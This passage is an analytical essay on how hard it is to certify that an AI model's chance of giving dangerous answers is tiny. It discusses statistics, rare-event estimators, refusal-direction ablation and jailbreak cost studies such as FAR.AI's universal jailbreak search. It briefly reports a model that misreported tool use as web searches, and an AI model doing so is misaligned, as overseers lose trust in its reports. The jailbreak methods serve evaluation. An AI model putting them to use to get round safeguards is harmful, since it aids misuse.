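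The tester has to measure s, which adds its own uncertainty. If the grader catches 45 of 50 known failures, the best estimate of s is 90%, but it could plausibly be below 80%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the tester can split the 5% error equally between the two measurements. For 3,000 clean responses, this gives an upper limit of 0.123% on the flagged rate and a lower limit of 78% on s. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper limit of 0.16% on the true failure rate.

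Even this assumes that the known failures are as easy to spot as the ones the model would produce. A grader trained on blatant examples may miss a correct answer hidden in a story or written in another language. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports no side effects, researchers ask how thorough its detection methods were. The same question applies to the prompts, and trying them on a model known to have the capability can help answer it.

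### What the certifier believed beforehand

The rule of three uses only the test result. Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a set of probabilities describing what someone believed before the test, and update it with the evidence. They can then calculate how likely the next million responses are to be clean, given the number of clean responses so far. The upper bound alone does not give this probability.

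A common starting point is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n clean responses, the chance that the next m are all clean is

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For 10,000 clean responses and a further million, this is 10,001 ÷ 1,010,001, or about 1%. Ten thousand successes in a row sound impressive, yet on this prior a failure somewhere in the next million is almost certain.

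The uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero, and someone who thinks the developer really has removed the knowledge may object to that. So suppose the certifier puts 50% on "exactly zero" and spreads the other 50% in some way. The way they spread it turns out to matter enormously:

| Belief before the test | Belief in "exactly zero" after 10,000 clean responses | Chance that the next million are clean |
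|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0% | 1% |
| 50% exactly zero, 50% uniform | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 50% exactly zero, 50% one in a million | 50.2% | 69% |

In the second row, nearly all of the uniform half is on rates such as 10% or 60%, which would have produced failures almost immediately. Passing the test rules those rates out, which makes a rate of exactly zero more probable. In the third row, a model with a one-in-a-million rate would have passed the test 99% of the time, so passing gives almost no evidence about which hypothesis is right. The chance of a clean million was 68% before the test and is 69% after it.

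The third row is the better guide for certifying an advanced model, because the plausible alternatives to a rate of zero are small rates. Nobody seriously believes that a model with careful safety training might give dangerous answers to 60% of plain requests, so we learn little by ruling that out. Also, the probability of a harmful response is rarely exactly zero, so putting half the prior on zero is usually hard to defend.

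Even priors meant to express ignorance can give very different upper limits. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new dye for X-ray images that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions, and the uniform prior gives almost exactly the same limit. Other priors that statisticians call uninformative can give limits arbitrarily close to zero, because they start with more weight on rates near 0 and 1.

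Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend using what is already known about the risk. The old dye had harmed about 15 patients in 10,000, so they assumed the same average risk for the new one, with a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 cases without harm, their 95% upper limit on the risk was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

However, the beta distribution they fitted to the two assumptions puts about two-thirds of the prior probability on a risk below one in a million. Few doctors would have given those odds for a dye whose predecessor harmed 1,500 patients in a million. The two assumptions sounded reasonable, but together they produced a strong belief in near-perfect safety, which accounts for much of the low final figure. A developer who offers a Bayesian argument for an AI model should show how much of the prior probability lies below the threshold.

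Winkler and colleagues have a good argument against relying on upper bounds alone, though. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the cautious upper bound of 0.023% for the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using their average estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. The deliberately high estimate of false alarms made a real illness look less likely. Similarly, a company that uses a high estimate of its misuse monitor's false-alarm rate could take a real alarm less seriously than it should.

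### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

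Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. For someone with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The formula gives software even odds of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Even odds of surviving another billion hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours first. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a strong prior could make up for a shorter test, but nearly all the confidence would then have to come from the prior. To reach even odds of a million failure-free hours after a test of only a thousand, an observer essentially has to believe in the million before the test starts.

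Both papers examine ways around the problem. One way is to keep testing and fixing the software, then extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

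Test results collected before a repair may also no longer apply after it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the software. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix other than running the repaired program for a long time without failures. An AI developer who retrains a model after a red team breaks it faces the same problem, because the clean responses collected before the retraining came from a different model.

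Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote, so that a failure requires at least two versions to be wrong at once. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written separately tend to fail on the same ones.

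Tests can't easily rule out such shared failures when they are rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times more often than they would if they failed independently. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A developer who wanted to show that a model's refusals and an external filter fail independently would face the same difficulty.

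A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If all n systems built with a development method have succeeded, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1/12, or about 8%, which is far too high if the target is one in a billion.

Regulators responded by limiting how reliable they would assume software to be. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better than that also had to have a separate safety system. Littlewood and Strigini present this as a way to avoid the problem, and it would suit AI too. A certifier who can show that a model's failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000 should report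 that figure and rely on other barriers to reduce the risk further.

Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. They thought this of little use for aircraft, whose computers already handle about ten inputs a second in flight. Language models are easier to test than flight computers in this respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At ten million responses a day, three billion responses would take 300 days and, at €0.001 each, cost €3 million.

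Checking those responses would be harder than generating them. An automated grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in a million would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and people would have to examine every one before concluding that the test had no failures.

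## Can probabilities too small to sample be estimated?

Ruling out a one-in-a-billion chance by ordinary sampling takes about three billion responses without a failure. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate very small probabilities from a few hundred or a few thousand responses. Some extrapolate from prompts that come close to causing a failure. Others deliberately make failures more common, then correct the estimate for the increase.

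Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, named this problem "low probability estimation". They worked with small models that always chose the most likely token, so only the prompt varied. One approach searched for prompts that led to the rare output, then corrected the estimate for favoring those prompts. The other fitted a curve to the model's scores for possible outputs and extrapolated it. Both gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and the search did best.

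Extrapolating from a model's internals can make a sample seem larger than it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for estimating probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The method splits each prompt's internal activations into two components and recombines components from different prompts, so a thousand prompts yield a million combinations. But the recombination is valid only if the two components are independent, and the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Unless the activations follow a bell curve, the components may still be dependent, which can bias the estimate.

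The later methods differ in what they vary and in how much access they need.

| Method | What varies | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from the worst prompts | The prompt, and in one version the answer too | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt |
| Importance sampling from a less safe model | The answer | The model's weights |
| Concentrating on inputs that fail | Mainly the prompt | Ordinary queries and a template for prompts |
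| Splitting a rare event into steps | Mainly the prompt | Ordinary queries and a graded score |
| Proved lower bounds | The answer | Token probabilities and internal activations |
| Deployment simulation | Both | Records of real conversations |

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Even if a model refuses every prompt in a test, some prompts come closer to success than others. Jones and colleagues measure how quickly the worst prompt gets worse as the set grows:

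1. Work out the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a small set, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note what fraction of the prompts reach each one.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b, where Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n reaches.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

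Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. A straight-line extrapolation assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. These forecasts depend heavily on a few prompts. If the one-in-1,000 figure were 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would be 0.3%.

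The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, that maximum follows one of three types of curve. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the Gumbel curve, one of the three, and acknowledge that a small set may not reach far enough into the tail for the assumption to hold.

The method was tested on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with 100,000 machine-written attack prompts for each. Forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 prompts, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of misuse cases.

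Across all the set sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average (on a logarithmic scale). The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and a certifier should worry most about those errors.

In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed sentence that contained the dangerous information, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. In another version, they let both the prompt and the answer vary and forecast the chance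 of at least one harmful answer across all the prompts. The average error was a factor of about 20.

None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and forecasts the worst of a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million. The method also assumes that prompts after release resemble the tested prompts and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

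### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model would answer it harmfully. They use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves often, then weight each one according to how likely the released model is to produce it.

To make the altered model, they compare the released model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it makes the model comply more often. If they remove too much, the altered model's answers become so unlike the released model's that the estimate is unreliable. They therefore use a tenth of the requests to tune the alteration, before sampling k answers to each request and calculating

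estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge considers answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that exact answer under the released model, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability under the altered one.

For example, suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the released model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The released model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer is then (100 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 answers had come from the released model instead, there would have been a 95% chance that none were harmful.

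The researchers compared estimates based on 1,000 answers with results from 10,000 ordinary answers per request on five open models. The two mostly agreed, and they report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, they left out requests for which none of the ordinary answers were harmful, so the comparison barely tested estimates below one in 10,000. Their estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4 is far outside the tested range. At that probability, about one in 200 billion ordinary answers would be harmful.

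The evidence that the method can identify dangerous wordings is better. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues picked the rewording with the highest estimate and sampled 100 ordinary answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of the reworded requests, compared with 11% of the originals.

Combining the estimates for many prompts brings in variation between prompts as well. If F(t) is the share of test prompts whose probability of harm is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

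1 − F(t)ⁿ

If 1% of test prompts exceed t, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does. The researchers used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they describe the split as random, which would normally put rewordings of the same request in both groups. The "unseen" prompts may therefore not have been very new. The formula also gives a risk of zero if no test prompt exceeds t, no matter how many prompts users send.

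### Concentrating on inputs that fail

Researchers can also apply importance sampling to prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) study models that get nearly every question right ("five nines" means 99.999%). They varied the names and numbers in arithmetic problems to make about 100,000 versions of each, and found that the few failures clustered. In one problem about juggling balls, a small OpenAI model made 82% of its errors when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

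Their procedure, the cross-entropy method, starts with random versions of a problem and identifies which values appear in the failures. It then makes those values more common in the next batch and repeats this ten times. Weights correct for the uneven sampling. If 2/7 appears in 2% of ordinary problems but in half of the new ones, each failure on a problem with 2/7 counts as 1/25 of a failure.

In the best case, this procedure matched the precision of ordinary sampling with 156 times fewer problems. It usually cut the number of problems by more than half, but saved almost nothing when failures were spread out. The researchers repeated the procedure 100 times per setting to check whether its 99% confidence intervals contained the true failure rate about 99% of the time, and they reported only the settings that passed. They could check this because they had already collected enough answers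 to know the true rate, but a certifier testing a new model would not know which settings to discard.

The method changes its mix of problems only after a batch that contains failures. Where Kim and colleagues found no failures, they used the exact binomial bound instead, which was 5.3 in a million after a million trials. They suggest extending the work to safety guardrails. An evaluator could vary the topic, language and pretext of harmful requests in the same way, but the method could not save any effort until some failures appeared.

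### Splitting a rare event into less rare steps

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, get round this by learning from partial failures. They measure how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. For length, their method, RareTrap, works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each answer.
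2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets a threshold that about one random prompt in ten passes.
3. Make small changes to those prompts to produce 900 more, undoing any change that takes the answer back below the threshold.
4. Set a higher threshold in the same way, and continue until enough answers reach the target length.

If F₁ means passing the first threshold and F_m means reaching the target, the probability of reaching the target is

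P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1})

Each factor after the first is the chance that a prompt passes one threshold, given that it passed the one before. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the target was 20,000. About 33.5% of the final set reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. This took 3,700 answers, and the same number of ordinary samples would have contained about one that reached the target.

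The figure applies only to RareTrap's artificial prompts, which are 40-token strings made from random numbers using a small "surrogate" model's numerical representations of tokens. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

Replacing the surrogate can change the estimate by up to a factor of about 100. For extreme repetition by Qwen3.8-27B, one surrogate gave an estimate of 5.0% and another gave 0.088%. Both may be correct, because they describe different sets of prompts. An evaluator can use one surrogate to compare two models, but cannot multiply the estimate by the number of real prompts to predict how many failures users will see.

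To validate RareTrap, the researchers ran it five times in each of four set-ups and compared the results with ordinary sampling. In every set-up, the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling. The researchers make no claim about its accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

Length is convenient to measure because an answer can be halfway to the target. For dangerous knowledge, an evaluator would need a score for partial success, such as the number of correct steps in a protocol. Some failures may occur without any earlier partial successes, particularly if somebody has deliberately hidden the behaviour behind a trigger.

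### Why a lower bound can refute a certificate but not grant one

The methods so far produce estimates, which may be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead prove that the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt is at least a certain amount. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. A search follows branches that are fairly probable and whose activations resemble those of harmful answers. When a checker marks a partial answer as harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the search adds the whole branch's probability to a running total. If y₁ to y_k are the separate harmful branches found, the true probability p satisfies

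p ≥ Pr(y₁) + Pr(y₂) + … + Pr(y_k)

Suppose one harmful branch consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.5, which multiply to one in 10,000. If a second harmful branch has a probability of three in 100,000, then p, the total probability of harmful output, is at least 1.3 in 10,000. A certificate that p is below one in a million would be false, and showing this requires no confidence level because it doesn't rely on random sampling.

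One of the experiments produced a refutation of this kind. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, about the best ways to rob a bank. At a temperature of 0.4, the search gave a proven lower bound of 1.34 in a million on the probability of a harmful response, just enough to refute a threshold of one in a million per response. At a temperature of 1.0, the lower bound was only about 1.8 in 100 million. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computing found nothing harmful at either temperature and gave an upper bound of about 10%. The true probability at 1.0 could therefore lie almost anywhere between 1.8 in 100 million and 10%, so the smaller lower bound does not show that the model was safer at that setting.

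A low lower bound cannot support a certificate because it counts only the harmful branches that the search found. A search that finds none proves only that the probability of a harmful answer is at least zero, which is true of every model. To prove that this probability is below one in a million, the search must find harmless answers with a combined probability of more than 99.9999%. If the tokens in a 100-token answer have a typical probability of 0.5 each, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so there would be far too many answers to check.

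The proof also assumes the checker's definition of harm. In the tests about explosives, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed ingredients. The bound therefore applies to the probability that those words appear, and bounding the probability of usable instructions would require a better checker.

### When the search misses a whole class of failures

Estimates can miss part of the risk, just as lower bounds can, but this is harder to notice because an estimate looks like a measurement of the whole risk. Importance sampling is "unbiased", meaning that the average over many runs would equal the true probability. But a certifier usually has only one run, and most runs can give estimates that are far too low.

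Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in English with probability one in a million and in Welsh with probability one in 10,000. An evaluator uses English examples to alter the model so that it readily gives harmful answers in English, but it is no more likely than before to give them in Welsh. A set of 500 samples from the altered model has a 95% chance of containing no harmful Welsh answer. If none appears, the estimate will be about one in a million, roughly 100 times too low. If the English answers all have similar weights, the calculated margin of error will also be small, so the estimate will look precise.

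In the other 5% of runs, a Welsh answer appears with a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to at least one in 500, about 20 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but hardly any run gives one close to the true value.

An estimate of zero can be misleading because it may not hold when the request is reworded. For the request about gender described earlier, Angell and colleagues' estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly 0.0 with the original wording but 14% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

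The other methods have similar problems. A rare type of attack missing from a small set of prompts will not affect the line used for forecasting. The cross-entropy method may find one cluster of failures early and then sample the rest of the prompts less often, which makes a second cluster harder to find. RareTrap's small changes may keep producing variants of the same few prompts.

Evaluators can reduce the danger by repeating the estimate with a model altered in a different way. Angell and colleagues mention further training and special prompts as other ways to alter it. If the estimates disagree, at least one altered model is missing something, although they could also agree because they all miss the same thing.

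Another precaution is to keep some ordinary samples in the mix, as Kim and colleagues do. Suppose half of 10,000 prompts come from the ordinary distribution and none of those 5,000 produces a failure. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.06%. The special sampling might give an estimate of one in a billion, but a certifier should report both figures because only the 0.06% bound covers failures that the special sampling did not find.

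### Comparing predictions with real use

OpenAI has compared a simpler method's predictions with a model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed an older model's last reply and had a new model write another. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and examined the new model's real conversations after its release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and both the prompts and the answers varied much as they do in ordinary use.

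According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, with errors of around tenfold at the extremes. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Overall, the predictions were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

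The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, either in the software that generates the replies or in how the tools behave. They calculate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly.

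The company that runs the system tested this fairly common behaviour using real conversations, and the prediction was still badly wrong. Estimates of one-in-a-billion probabilities have had no comparable test, so there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate. They may still help evaluators decide which prompts or models to examine first.

Deployment simulation also can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of never appearing in a sample of a million, so the company still relies on red teams and targeted tests to look for the rarest failures.

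## What changes when an attacker searches instead of sampling at random?

Attackers choose their prompts. Suppose only one prompt in a billion gets a dangerous answer out of a model, but that prompt works every time. Someone who sends random prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance per response, while someone who found the prompt on a forum has a 100% chance with the same model. A certifier therefore can't give an elicitation probability for attackers without also stating their skill, access and budget.

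An attacker's skill alone can multiply the share of attacks that work reliably by more than ten. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared attacks assembled at random with attacks that an experienced red-teamer built from the same parts. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's reliably got past the safeguards.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards altogether. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's red-teaming, Davies (2025) reports far less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers have than in protecting models they can only query.

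More attempts also help an attacker, but repeating the same request helps less than the exposure formula predicts. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and put each one to 15 open-weight models five times. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the models complied in about 15% of runs, and they complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of the requests. If the tries had been independent, the second figure would have been 56%. For the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the rate was 44.2% per run and 68.3% over five tries, where independence would have given 95%. As in Anthropic's prompt-injection test, the successes were concentrated in certain cases, so repeating a request that a model consistently refuses helps little, and an attacker who notices this will try something else.

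### One campaign is one trial

When an attacker reads a refusal and rewrites the prompt, the second attempt depends on the first. If a red team tries 5,000 prompts this way over a week and none succeeds, the certifier has learned only that one adaptive attacker failed in a week. Treating the prompts as 5,000 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.06% on the success rate, by the rule of three. That figure applies only to the prompts this team wrote, and the next team will write different ones.

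Each campaign therefore counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. The formula for clean results still applies, with n as the number of campaigns. The last column assumes 40 hours of expert work per campaign.

| Clean campaigns | 95% upper bound per campaign | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40 |
| 5 | 45% | 200 |
| 10 | 26% | 400 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,200 |
| 299 | 1% | about 12,000 |

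Thirty campaigns without a success would be an unusually thorough test, but that result is still consistent with a success rate as high as 9.5%. At that rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of ten equally capable attackers would succeed. Lowering the per-campaign bound to one in a million this way would take about three million campaigns, which nobody can run.

The campaigns also have to be independent. If five teams run six campaigns each, and every team repeats its favourite methods with the same result each time, the test has five trials and the bound is 45%. If the developer fixes weaknesses between campaigns, the count starts again. The budget has to stay the same throughout, since 30 unsuccessful 40-hour campaigns don't rule out success in the 41st hour.

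The success rate per person can be much higher than the rate per message. In a public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's public record of safety tests. Only 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but 1,179 people, or 26%, succeeded at least once. Those people averaged 133 successes each.

Neither percentage is quite what a certifier needs. Some participants may have given up after a few messages, which hardly counts as a campaign, and the 26% includes anyone who succeeded against at least one of the models.

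### Measuring effort instead

Since a small probability per campaign is so hard to demonstrate, a certifier might instead ask how much an attacker has to spend to succeed. European data-protection law already uses a similar test, based on the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify a person.

Cryptographers have long rated ciphers by their work factor, the amount of computing that the best known attack requires. Finding a 128-bit key by trial and error takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses on average, more than any attacker could make. A wrong guess rules out only that key, so it doesn't help the attacker make better guesses. A model's refusals can reveal much more about what to try next. A technique that works against a model also works for anybody who copies it, whereas finding one person's key leaves everyone else's safe.

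Security certification is a closer parallel. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The combined score is called the attack potential. The certificate shows what level of attacker the product resists, so buyers can see what was assumed about the attacker.

AI developers have started to rate attacks in a similar way. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed scores that depend partly on how easily someone can deploy the attack. Anthropic has published an early draft of its own severity framework. Both grade known attacks, but a certifier has to estimate how much effort it would take to find an unknown one.

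### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues made the most detailed attempt at such an estimate. In June and July 2026, they tested the models for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get a model past its safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain.

They collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, which combine into more than 100 million different attacks. From these they drew 1,000 largely at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack had to pass three rounds in a domain:

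1. It had to work on at least four of eight requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 different requests.
3. Finally, it had to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests, in which case it counted as universal.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak (random search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
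| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 figures are the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's whole random search against Grok 4.5 cost only about $3,700. An attacker drawing at random would need about 16 attacks on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only one or two if drawing from the expert's list.

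The researchers also found no universal jailbreak for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. That result is weaker than it may sound, because an attack that worked on half the requests in every domain would not count as universal. They also gave each model each of the 360 requests ten times without any attack. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer at least once to one request, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15. So we can't infer from a certificate of "no known universal jailbreak" whether a model will ever give a harmful answer to a single request.

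Single attempts sometimes succeed against newer models too. In tests in November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that one attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of succeeding for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% and 6.2%, respectively.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

For models with no universal jailbreak, the average cost would mean dividing by zero. Timm and colleagues use a different formula, which models an attacker who tries one attack after another:

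expected cost ≈ price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried before success

(A further factor corrects for near-duplicates.) When none of 1,000 attacks succeeds, the last term has no upper limit, so the researchers use the rule of three and calculate as if three had worked. About one attack in 334 would then succeed, so the attacker would expect to try about 334.

They conclude with 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. But the formula gives an average cost, so some attackers will find it for less. If one attack in 334 works, an attacker who spends a tenth of the average cost has nearly a 10% chance of finding it.

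The $14,200 figure is also of little use for judging any particular model, because it is the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, even though query prices differ between models. For Grok 4.5, whose biology domain is one of the twelve, the figure looks too high. The entire random search of that model cost about $3,700 for all five domains, so trying a third of the attacks would have cost about $1,200.

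FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), stresses the gap between $58 and more than $14,000, but the first figure is an average from one calculation and the second is a bound from another. When the researchers use the attacker formula for every model, breaking Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in the four domains where it failed, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. The bound is 24 to 139 times as high as these costs. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so it deserves more trust than the dollar amounts.

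Even a clean search of this size could miss many working attacks. If the 1,000 attempts had been drawn uniformly from 100 million combinations, the upper bound on the share that work would be 0.3%, or about 300,000 attacks. The draws weren't quite uniform, because the researchers spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies, or about 43 draws each. A clean result for one strategy therefore rules out only success rates above 6.7%.

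The expert's 500 attacks don't help much with this, because they came from one person who did not tailor them to any model. They are a single trial if we count campaigns rather than attacks. The researchers also left out adaptive attacks, which they say can be particularly effective against the best-protected models but cost much more to run. The study therefore excludes the kind of attack most likely to succeed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

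### What the grader missed

Three automated checks had to agree before a response counted as harmful. To measure the checks' errors, five FAR.AI red-teamers labelled 600 responses by hand. They found 246 successful attacks, and the checks had missed 58 of them (23.6%).

The usual correction, dividing the bound by the grader's sensitivity, isn't enough here because an attack must score at least 75% to count as universal. If the grader misses 23.6% of successes on every kind of request, an attack that really works 90% of the time will score about 69% and won't count. It would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would be expected to score only 67%.

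The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten of the expert's attacks passed the biology test against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the grader may partly explain some of the clean results in biology.

The grader's miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown because the hand-labelled sample contained no successes among the 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. All 246 successes came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The red-teamers had initially marked five GPT-5.5 responses as successes, all of which the grader had missed, but reviewers who reread them without seeing the earlier verdicts decided that none was a success. Borderline cases like these could change a result of zero successes.

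Other graders might have produced quite different prices. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight common graders to the same 520 responses from a Llama 3 model under attack, and the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. If the price is the money spent divided by the number of successes, the choice of grader alone could change it fourfold.

### Expert hours

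The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long its team takes to break models. Davies reports that the team broke one model in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Within a single model, attacks took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Breaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours.

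Davies attributes most of the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The same model was about 30 times harder to break in the domain where its developer had made the most effort, which supports this explanation. It also means that a certificate for one domain can't use a figure from another.

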